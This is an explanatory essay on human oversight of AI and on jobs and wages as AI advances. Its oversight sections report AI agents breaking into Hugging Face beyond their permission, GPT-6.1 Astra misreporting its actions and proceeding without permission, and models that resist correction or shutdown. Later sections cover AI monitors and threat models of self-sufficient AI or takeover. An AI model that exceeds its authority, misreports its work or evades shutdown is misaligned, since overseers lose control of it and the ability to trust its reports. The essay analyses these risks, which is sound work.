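The AI deletes the files because it expects to lose 54 cents by waiting. Its arithmetic is right, and it is trying to benefit the owner. Given its mistaken belief, it would wait only for a supervisor who was wrong less than about 5% of the time. We therefore can't tell from an AI's own confidence whether its supervisors are unnecessary.

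A record of results might reveal the mistake. If the AI expected about 10 harmful deletions in 1,000 and there were 300, its owner would know not to trust its estimates. But nobody has such a record for actions that no AI has taken before, and people may want to supervise those actions most.

Designers can't solve this by making every AI extremely uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI with more uncertainty than the evidence warranted accepted correction more readily but was less useful. The loss of usefulness was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from.

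Later work examines what happens when the original assumptions fail. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model from bell-curve beliefs and people who err mostly on small matters to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an AI that misjudges how rational people are may resist correction even if it was built to learn what they want. *The Oversight Game* cites a result that private information can lead even an AI with the right aims to resist shutdown. For example, if the AI knows that the files are duplicates and the owner doesn't, it may expect her to stop a harmless deletion.

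The original game also assumes that the person's decision is the AI's only way to learn more about *U*. If the AI could also learn about *U* by reading her emails, it might disable the switch, read them and then decide. An AI that knows far more than its supervisors, and has other ways to learn what they want, would have much less reason to wait for them. So the game's argument for deference gets weaker as AI surpasses people, even if people still need the ability to stop it.

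One alternative is to build deference into the AI directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this for "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. It uses a strict order of priorities, so that success at a task can't make up for disabling the off switch. This deference doesn't depend on how sure the AI is about people's preferences. The paper's guarantee applies to an AI that has those priorities, and developers would still have to make sure that training produced them.

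### What obedience costs

A system that always defers to people will also carry out their mistaken orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot (meaning any autonomous system) that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to infer what she wants, then does what it thinks is best for her. They prove that if the second robot has an accurate model of the person and makes the best use of her orders, it does at least as well on average as the first. The obedient robot does equally well only if she never gives a wrong order.

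When a person makes more mistakes in her orders, a robot eventually gains more from disobeying her. But it also takes longer to learn when to disobey, because her orders are a poorer guide to what she wants. Once the robot has learned her preferences, it follows an order only if that order is the best choice.

This result depends on the robot's model being accurate. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the model left out some of the things the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an AI that thinks a landlord cares only about rent will treat it as a mistake when he chooses a tenant who offers less, and if it overrides him, he loses the reliable tenant he wanted. Adding irrelevant things to the model was much safer than leaving out relevant ones. The robot then obeyed more than it needed to, but still did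 better than one that always obeyed.

The robot can also check whether its model of the person's preferences is incomplete. It obeys the first ten orders and tests whether any preferences it can represent would make each one the best choice. If too many orders fail this test, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete. The check can't detect a missing preference if the preferences in the model can still explain the orders.

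Milli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The deletion example supports this. If the AI is right that only 1% of deletions are harmful, waiting for a supervisor who errs 10% of the time costs 54 cents per deletion. If the true figure is 30%, waiting saves $12.80 per deletion. If these are the only two possibilities, the AI should wait when there is more than about a 4% chance that the 1% figure is wrong.

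### Capable agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a difficult cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for AI developers, to look for solutions to the test. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI listed persistence at seemingly impossible tasks among the causes. Some agents objected on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place. The agents had the technical ability their task required, but they did not have permission to break in.

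Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model had improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The persistence that helps an agent finish a hard task may also lead it to take actions it isn't permitted to take.

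The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it judged that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The overconfident AI in the off-switch game similarly uses its own estimate of the harm to decide whether it needs permission. These tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

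All three cases involve one company's models and come from people looking for failures, so the cases don't show how often capable agents exceed their authority. They also don't show that each new model will be worse. But they are enough to reject the assumption that an AI that is good at its task will also stay within its authority.

The human supervisors had mixed success. Engadget reports that people noticed agents getting around their restrictions in May. OpenAI closed that route, but agents kept finding others through June. When a related outage occurred in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know that agents were communicating without permission. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After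 It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This kind of oversight was probably easier, because a company can spend weeks deciding whether to release a model, while an agent may act within seconds.

### Preferences, responsibility and legitimacy

Even if every AI system stayed within its limits, people might still be needed for other reasons. One is that the AI serves preferences that come from them, such as the landlord's wish to keep his garage. An AI might eventually predict his wishes well, as the robots in the simulations did, but the evidence would still come from him, and he could change his mind. This is a reason to consult him and let him reverse decisions, rather than to have someone check every clause of the lease. A supervisor may be a poor source of other people's preferences. The insurer's examiner, for example, works for the insurer, and the claimants may want something different.

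Someone also has to answer for harm. If the insurer's AI wrongly refuses to pay for a house destroyed by fire, the owner will want an explanation and compensation. The insurer can pay, and it chose the system and profits from it. Fining the AI would achieve nothing. Requiring an examiner to sign each refusal adds little if she has thirty seconds per claim and no real power to disagree, and it could let the insurer blame her for an error she had no chance of catching. Responsibility belongs with people who can change or withdraw the system, and they don't need to review every claim.

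Finally, some decisions may be legitimate only if people make them. Even if an AI could predict every election perfectly, few voters would accept its forecast in place of an election, because the purpose of voting is to let citizens decide. Jury trials may be similar. It is less clear which other decisions belong in this group, but the case for leaving a decision to people is much stronger for choosing how severely to punish a crime than for finding duplicate invoices.

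Even for such decisions, people could use AI to gather evidence and compare options. But if they approved whatever it recommended, they would be making the decision in name only. They might also lose political influence, even if each recommendation was good.

### Oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act makes some human oversight compulsory. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them during use, including by overriding their output or stopping them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website. The Act's purpose is broader than accuracy. A 2025 proposal to amend it, published by the Council of the EU, mentions health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of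 law.

These duties don't apply yet. The amended Act postpones them from 2026 and 2027 to two later dates:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to certain sensitive uses. Cobalt, a law firm, gives recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control as examples.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI in products that existing EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

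According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), when a system for one of the sensitive uses reaches the market before the 2027 date, it has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged recruitment system without ever having to meet Article 14.

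### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Requiring human oversight by law doesn't make it effective. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, people often can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies can make it seem acceptable to use a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it. The vendors and agencies responsible for the algorithm can then avoid blame, which may fall on the person operating it.

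Green has made similar criticisms of oversight by companies. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comments on the banning of Gmail accounts. He said the human overseers have many cases and little time, and may not be good at judging the decisions anyway.

In the deletion example, a supervisor can improve a system that nobody should use. If 30% of deletions are harmful, the unsupervised AI loses $8 on average. A supervisor who is wrong 40% of the time reduces the average loss to $1.80 (0.7 × 10 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 50 × 0.4 = −1.80). A study comparing the AI with and without her would find that oversight works, but the organisation would lose nothing if it didn't use the AI at all. If it adopted the system only because a person would be checking it, having a supervisor led to the loss.

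Green therefore proposes that institutions, not individual operators, should do most of the overseeing. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

This seems a better answer to the problems of responsibility and legitimacy than having a person sign each decision. It still relies on human oversight, but people decide whether to use a system instead of trying to catch its mistakes one by one. But approval comes before the system is in use. An agency might approve an algorithm on good evidence and discover a year later that it fails on a new kind of case, so someone would still need the power to withdraw it.

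### Could AI systems supervise each other?

If people are slow and miss errors, AI systems could do much of the supervising. They can read everything an agent writes, and they don't get bored. In the original deletion example, where 10% of deletions are harmful, a human supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time produces an average of $7.60, while an AI supervisor that is wrong 2% of the time would produce $8.72.

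AI companies already use automated monitoring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent got around its network restrictions during training. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A monitor that could pause the run itself might have stopped it much sooner, although it would also have paused some harmless runs. People could then decide whether to restart the paused runs.

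But an AI supervisor may share the agent's mistakes. If 30% of deletions are harmful but the agent's estimate is 1%, a supervisor that is a copy of the agent may approve every deletion and leave the average loss at $8. A person who is wrong 10% of the time would turn that loss into an average gain of $4.80. An AI supervisor would have to catch about 85% of the harmful deletions to match that gain, even if it never blocked a useful one.

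AI systems may also share the wrong aims. In the Hugging Face incident, agents adopted goals from one another, which weakens the case for relying on one agent to restrain another. Some agents did object, but their objections failed because the other agents could continue anyway. An objector with the power to stop the whole group might have prevented the break-in.

Someone would also have to check the AI supervisors. People could plant known violations and see whether the supervisors report them, which takes far less time than reading everything the agents do. The results would be less reliable if a supervisor could recognise the tests, just as GPT-6 Astra's behaviour may have depended on whether it recognised a simulation.

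AI supervisors couldn't decide what the landlord wants, compensate the owner of the burnt house or vote on behalf of citizens, however accurate they became. People would still have to do these things, but a company might need only a few staff to set the limits and take responsibility, whereas checking every decision would take thousands.

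## Would people who add nothing to AI's work still earn a living?

They could, because someone who adds nothing to an AI's work may still be able to do the task alone. The comparisons so far covered only what a person adds when the AI is already on the task. But an employer can also give the task to the person and use the AI for something else, or not pay for the AI at all. Whether the person could live on the wage depends mostly on how cheap AI becomes and whether anyone prefers to buy from a person.

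Suppose the examiner gets 70 of 100 claims right alone, while the insurer's AI gets 80 right with or without her. She adds nothing as the AI's partner. But if computing is so scarce that running the AI on those claims costs $5,000, and she charges $1,000, the insurer saves $4,000 by using her instead. If each correct verdict is worth $100, her ten extra errors lose the insurer $1,000, so it still comes out $3,000 ahead.

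Most workers can also lose their jobs while some people are still needed to improve the AI's work. An insurer might keep two of its 100 examiners for this and lay off the other 98.

### Why hire someone who is worse at everything?

Economists answer this with comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up to do a task rather than on who does it best. Suppose an AI and a person can both write reports and give lessons of equal quality, but at very different speeds:

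| | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | What one lesson costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 reports |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 report |

A company has an hour of an AI's time and an hour of a person's, and wants one lesson and as many reports as possible. If the AI gives the lesson, it takes three minutes and then writes 95 reports. The person writes one more, for a total of 96. If the person gives the lesson, the AI writes 100. So the person should teach, even though the AI teaches 20 times as fast. Without her, the company would have the lesson and 95 reports, so hiring her is worth five reports.

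Her wage depends on the price of the AI. If an hour of AI costs $2,000, a lesson from the AI costs $100, and nobody will pay her more for an equally good one. She gives one lesson an hour, so she can earn at most $100 an hour. If an hour of AI costs $2, she can earn at most $0.10. Her comparative advantage is in teaching in both cases. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues, people can keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks while wages collapse and most jobs disappear.

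### Could computing power stay scarce?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that AI could remain expensive enough to keep human wages high. AI needs computing power and people don't, so a limit on computing power restricts only AI. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer, so society does better if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

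When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that this outcome is possible rather than certain. But he doesn't think cheaper computing would prevent it, because more AI makes society richer, and spending that extra wealth raises the value of AI's best uses. Diverting AI to anything else therefore means giving up more and more value, however much AI there is.

Smith's argument leaves out the supply of AI. If companies can build another unit of computing for $50, they will keep building until the price falls to about $50, however valuable the engineering it could do. Customers can then pay for both an AI engineer and an AI doctor instead of choosing between them. A shortage of human doctors takes decades to fix, but a company can copy an AI doctor as soon as it has another machine to run it on. The argument therefore works only if demand for computing keeps outrunning supply.

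Some evidence suggests that it might. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, although a more expensive factory may also make much more powerful chips. In *Discussion*, a response to another economist's model of AGI, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that the yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite an estimate that employing people for visual tasks AI can already do would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

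Better algorithms also make AI cheaper. Thompson and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as using 22,000 times more computing to train them. If the amount of computing needed for a lesson keeps falling, the teacher's maximum wage falls too, even if chips stop improving.

### When hiring someone for free would cost too much

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, raises several problems that his example ignores. One is that people may do worse work, not just slower work. In the example, an appointment with the AI is worth $1,000 to the patient, and one with a human doctor is worth $200. If the AI charges $900, the patient gains $100 by choosing it, so the doctor has to charge less than $100 to compete. If the AI charges $800 or less, she can't offer a better deal even by working for free. She may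 find other work, but a low wage won't always make up for lower quality.

Employers also have to find people, agree on terms and explain the work. The AI in the earlier example needs three minutes to give a lesson, so if it spends three minutes briefing the human teacher, hiring her saves no AI time.

People may also be unable to change jobs quickly enough. Smith himself imagines AI taking over medicine and people taking it back a decade later, when AI has more valuable uses, by which time the medical schools would have closed.

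Finally, most jobs use equipment or materials. If an AI surgeon saves more patients per hour in an operating theatre than a human surgeon does, the hospital won't want to give her the theatre, however little she charges. The same problem arises with the land and energy that people need to live.

### Land, energy and horses

A wage of $0.10 an hour may not be as bad as it sounds, because the things AI makes also get cheaper. When an hour of AI costs $2,000, a report costs $20, and the teacher's maximum wage of $100 buys five reports. When an hour of AI costs $2, a report costs two cents, and her $0.10 still buys five. She could write only one report in an hour herself, so at either price she is better off than she was before AI, measured in things that AI makes cheaply.

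She would struggle to afford the things that AI doesn't make cheaper. If rent stays at $1,000 a month, she can't pay it on a wage of $0.10 an hour. Rent could even rise if data centres compete with people for land and energy.

Smith recognises that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford food. Cash crops may have worsened a famine in India in a similar way in the late 1800s. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or limiting AI's use of resources, and in his repost he supports some legal limit on data centres. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this shifts the argument from economics to politics. That seems right, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, and a government could protect people's access to food and housing whether or not they had jobs.

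Horses are the usual warning, because their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived even though they had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that feed had become cheaper, but horses also took up urban land and people's time, which both had more profitable uses, so a horse was too expensive to keep even if it pulled a cart for almost nothing.

The comparison with horses fails in some ways. People bred horses for their work and stopped when they no longer needed it, but parents don't have children because employers want more staff. Unlike horses, people can also own land and shares in AI companies, vote for pensions, and retrain for new jobs. Retraining won't help much if AI can do the new jobs too. Ownership and votes would give people income, but wouldn't raise the value of their work. The fate of horses is therefore a better guide to what people's labour might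 be worth than to whether people would survive.

### An economy in which computing keeps growing

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if AI can do all work and computing grows without limit. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is:

X = L + Q / α

Here *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing used for that work, and *α* is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo defines AGI as technology that makes *α* finite for every kind of work. In the example above, *α* is 1/20 of an AI hour for each hour of human teaching. The model adds the human work to the AI's, so human-AI teams in the model have no synergy, meaning that a person never makes an AI better at a task.

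Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing unless more of it gets done or its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, science, and national security. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can grow without more of it, which may be true of crafts, hospitality, customer support, and academic economics.

He proves that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of it for people, because the number of people is fixed in the model while computing keeps growing. If people did all the farming, for example, the food supply would hold back everything else, and it would soon be worth using some computing on farming. People may still farm alongside the AI, but only supplementary work can remain entirely human.

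In the long run, people who compete with AI earn the value of the computing they save. For the teacher, that is 1/20 of the price of an AI hour. People whose work nobody has automated earn less than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, because at a higher wage, automating their work would save money. According to Fortune, Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper makes the weaker claim that much of today's work "may never be automated", and wages in those jobs would not rise.

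Even if wages hold steady, labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Suppose 1,000 people each work for an hour, and each saves 1/20 of an AI hour. Together they are worth 50 AI hours, however much computing the economy has:

| AI hours available | Value of all human work, in AI hours | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 49,950 | 50 | 0.1% |

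In the last row, removing everyone would reduce output by only 0.1%. By Cotra's thresholds, this economy is far past parity, because removing the AI would reduce output by 99.9%. But it hasn't reached supremacy, because output still falls slightly when people leave. A 1% tax on income from AI would raise about ten times what everyone earns from work. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the income from AI or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns.

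### Would wages fall?

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without any AI. If they were lower, workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AGI, where their old way of producing things would still work. But as he acknowledges, this assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would also need farmland, and its residents may not be able to outbid AI companies for it. He thinks AI would help by expanding the supply of land and energy.

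Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's proof compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already have some automation, and replacing their remaining skills might leave them worse off. Materials such as rare earth minerals could also limit growth. The proof covers total wages, so a translator could lose most of her income while others gained. In Restrepo's model, wages fall suddenly for people with a particular skill if a breakthrough automates the last task that only they could do. If a shortage of computing delays automation, the change is gradual.

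Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation also made workers more productive. It finds that labour's share in the US and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that maximises wages, so more automation should raise pay. By the same reasoning, automation could lower pay once the share fell below that level.

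*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a different model to show when AI reduces labour's share of income without reducing wages. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace people. It is roughly the percentage by which employers increase their use of AI relative to people when people become 1% more expensive relative to AI. More AI reduces labour's share if the elasticity is above 1, but it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above 1/*a*, where *a* is the share of income that goes to other capital, such as buildings and machines. If that share is one third, AI raises wages while reducing labour's share whenever the elasticity is between 1 and 3.

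These results are reassuring about AI that still partly depends on people, but less so about AI that can replace them completely. If a company can always replace a worker with a fixed amount of AI, the elasticity of substitution is infinite, and more AI lowers wages unless the economy also adds enough buildings and machines. Restrepo's model avoids this fall in wages because it includes no other scarce capital.

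### Buyers who want a person

The limit on the teacher's wage disappears if her students want a human teacher. Sport is the clearest example because, as Thompson and colleagues note, people watch it for human struggle and achievement. A robot that runs 100 metres in five seconds doesn't put sprinters out of work. Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a "human touch", and asks who would insist on a human therapist if the AI were always available and never tired. The assumption is plausible for patients who mainly want to get better, but it doesn't hold for sport.

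In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas predicts that spending and jobs will move to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for human involvement. He includes nursing, teaching, hospitality, child care and art. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, partly because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Imas expects the same to happen with most ordinary goods as AI makes them cheap, leaving people more to spend on human company and attention.

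In one experiment, people bid for art prints. A human-made print was worth 44% more when it was the only copy, while an AI-generated one was worth only 21% more. This shows that AI involvement makes a print feel less exclusive, but the experiment didn't measure how much extra people would pay for a human nurse.

Philip Trammell, another economist, agrees that some goods are "human-intrinsic". In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he says that the usual argument that labour's share of income will collapse is too quick because it ignores them. But he doubts that growing wealth will be enough to sustain demand for them. In a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that at any given time the rich spend more than the poor on such goods, and that this seems to have been true since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer, yet we spend almost none of our income on performers,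 presumably because inventors have given us so many other things to buy. AI could speed up such inventions. Imas replies in the essay that he isn't predicting a stable labour share, only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether buyers pay more for human involvement. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds. For other games, a second AI model wrote a single instruction to the same agent and could not play the result. Other people then said how much they would pay to play each game instead of a basic version.

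Buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for games that people had directed. Professionals such as game developers and graphic designers also did worse than the AI. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs had expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17. Telling buyers who had designed each game didn't measurably change the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

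This is direct evidence against paying people to direct a product's design just because buyers like human involvement. It is weaker evidence about nurses and teachers, since the buyers never met the designers and played for about a minute. The games were also easy to copy, so they lacked the exclusivity that Imas considers important.

Sellers of human work may also have to prove that a human made it. Buyers in the game experiment couldn't tell whether a game had a human designer. They put the chance at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the others. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for systems that certify human work, but finds no evidence yet that such work commands a lasting price premium.

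Tastes may also change. In the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who had already used AI for a task tended to want more of that task automated. Using AI may have made them want more automation, or they may have tried it because they already liked automation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling tended to want less of it.

One reason to expect paid work to continue is that some customers prefer human providers. This reason depends less on people's accuracy than the others do, because an AI can't compete by improving its work if the customer is paying for a person. But if millions of people lose other jobs and become waiters or carers, competition among them could keep their wages low even though no AI can replace them.

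### Jobs directing and supervising AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will involve controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over manual tasks and people moved to operating and monitoring the machines. They expect companies to keep people in control mostly because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly errors.

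Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction assumes that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI. They accept that chess is an exception, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the computer, but they expect few others. If most fields were like chess and people added nothing to AI's work, the main commercial reason for hiring human controllers would disappear. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* makes a similar objection to the comparison with past automation. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to brain work, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced that too.

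People would still need to specify what they want, but they might not be paid for it. The landlord who explained that he wanted to keep his garage did so as a customer, and nobody paid him for it. Some people, such as product designers, now earn money by predicting what other people want, but an AI could become better at that. The participants in the game experiment were predicting what buyers much like themselves would want, and the AI did it better.

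*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects checking AI's work to become the scarce skill as AI makes other work cheap, because people still need to know whether the result is what they intended. The paper also warns that companies are eliminating the junior jobs in which future checkers would learn. A shortage of good checkers would raise their pay, but only while people can check better or more cheaply than AI systems. Imas considers monitoring AI a transitional job and expects jobs to last where customers want a person to do the work.

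Some supervisors might keep their jobs even if they never improved a decision. *What will remain for people to do* argues that certain tasks may require human moral judgment, and that the law may require a person to hold the power to stop an AI. The cost of an AI supervisor then wouldn't limit the human's wage, because the employer couldn't legally use one instead. But the number of jobs depends on how the law is written. Requiring one person for every ten AI agents could create millions of jobs, while requiring only one responsible person per company would create very few.

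## What would people lose if AI systems no longer needed them?

Even with a secure income, people could lose safety, influence and purpose if AI systems no longer needed them. Being needed gives people some safety, because anyone who depends on them has a reason to keep them alive. It also gives them influence over companies and governments that can't run without their work. And many people find purpose in being useful. Each of these losses can happen without the others, though discussions of AI often treat them as one. A retired teacher, for example, may miss being useful but still be safe and able to vote.

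### Safety: could AI survive without people?

An AI system that killed the people who run the power stations would soon lose electricity. If its goals require it to keep running, it has a reason to keep those people alive. That reason disappears with what Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI", a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing if every person died.

Self-sufficiency requires more of AI than supremacy in office work, which means only that output would rise if the people left. AI could run every office better without people and still depend on them to repair the power grid. As Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence, a self-sufficient AI population would have to maintain its chips, buildings and power supply. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, but it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new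 data centres. It would also need substitutes for materials that ran out, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

The systems also need to be doing this work already, or be able to take it over quickly. If people still ran the power stations by hand on the day they died, even a very capable AI might not build enough robots before the power failed. But self-sufficiency is in one respect easier to reach than supremacy, because the robots could be slow and wasteful as long as they kept everything going.

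According to Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra thinks AI will outperform the best experts at everything people do remotely on a computer by the early 2030s, and could do the same for physical work within another year or two.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* compares forecasts by Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

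They first disagree about robots. Factories already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours, especially their hands, which lack our sense of touch and fine control. He is even more concerned about durability. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

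Cotra asks whether we should simply extrapolate the growth in production once robots are good enough. Suppose factories make 10,000 suitable robots this year and double their output every year. The table shows how many years of production it would take to have a given number of working robots.

| Working robots needed | If robots never wear out | If each lasts one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 years | 14 years |
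| 10 million | 10 years | 17 years |
| 100 million | 14 years | 20 years |

Poor durability adds six or seven years, and so does needing 100 million robots instead of 1 million. By this arithmetic, Cotra's ten years is possible only if production grows faster than assumed or if about 10 million durable robots are enough. Lee himself estimates that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years, and he doesn't think anyone has the prototype yet.

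Lee also doubts that companies will want robots that can do everything. A cheaper machine bolted to the factory floor can do most of a job if someone brings it parts and repairs it. People might then do only 1% of the work, but the work would stop without them. Automating that last 1% may take a long time, as it has with self-driving cars. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

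Tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable AI will be able to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. The second answer works only if the existing chips and power stations last until the AI systems have learned to replace them.

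Lee isn't sure that automation would be so profitable, since a chip factory without people might not run much faster. Cotra replies that AI companies need more factories rather than faster ones. Lee agrees that more factories would be valuable, but suspects that the limit on building them is specialists' knowledge, which is also the hardest thing to automate.

Chip factories rely on many obscure products, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have less incentive to automate production of these. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions from the same broad training.

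Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people AI would need shortly before it needed none. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more, possibly tens of millions, which is how many Cotra guesses it needs today. He expects the remaining human tasks to be scattered around the world. If the chips depend on a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine. The number matters because AI systems could bribe or coerce a few thousand people much more easily than millions.

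Cotra also thinks AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

Lee and Cotra mostly agree that the things to watch over the next few years are the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands. But if robotics improved quickly while factories bought few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would instead look at how much of the whole supply chain machines of any shape had taken over.

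Lee has the better evidence about automating the last few percent of physical work, which has repeatedly taken longer than engineers expected. But his examples predate the much more intelligent AI that Cotra assumes will help with the engineering. If she is wrong about that help, her ten-year forecast looks much too short.

### Being needed is weak protection

Even if Lee is right, people may be less safe than his forecast suggests. Slave owners needed their slaves but still treated them terribly. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while they still needed people for important physical tasks. Lee similarly thinks that a decade or more before robots could replace people, AI could in theory make all the important decisions for a society while people with cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

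AI's ability to manage without people would not by itself kill anyone. AI systems, or the people who control them, would also need a reason to harm others, and everyone else would have to be unable to stop them. Self-sufficiency removes one deterrent against such harm, which only ever worked on an AI whose goals required it to survive.

### Influence: would institutions still serve people?

People could also lose influence without any AI trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more, though we rarely notice it because we have never seen a society without it.

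A government, for example, needs people to earn the money it taxes, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs officials to carry out its policies and soldiers to put down revolts, and any of them may refuse. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that can ignore their citizens. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the police, every government could be in that position.

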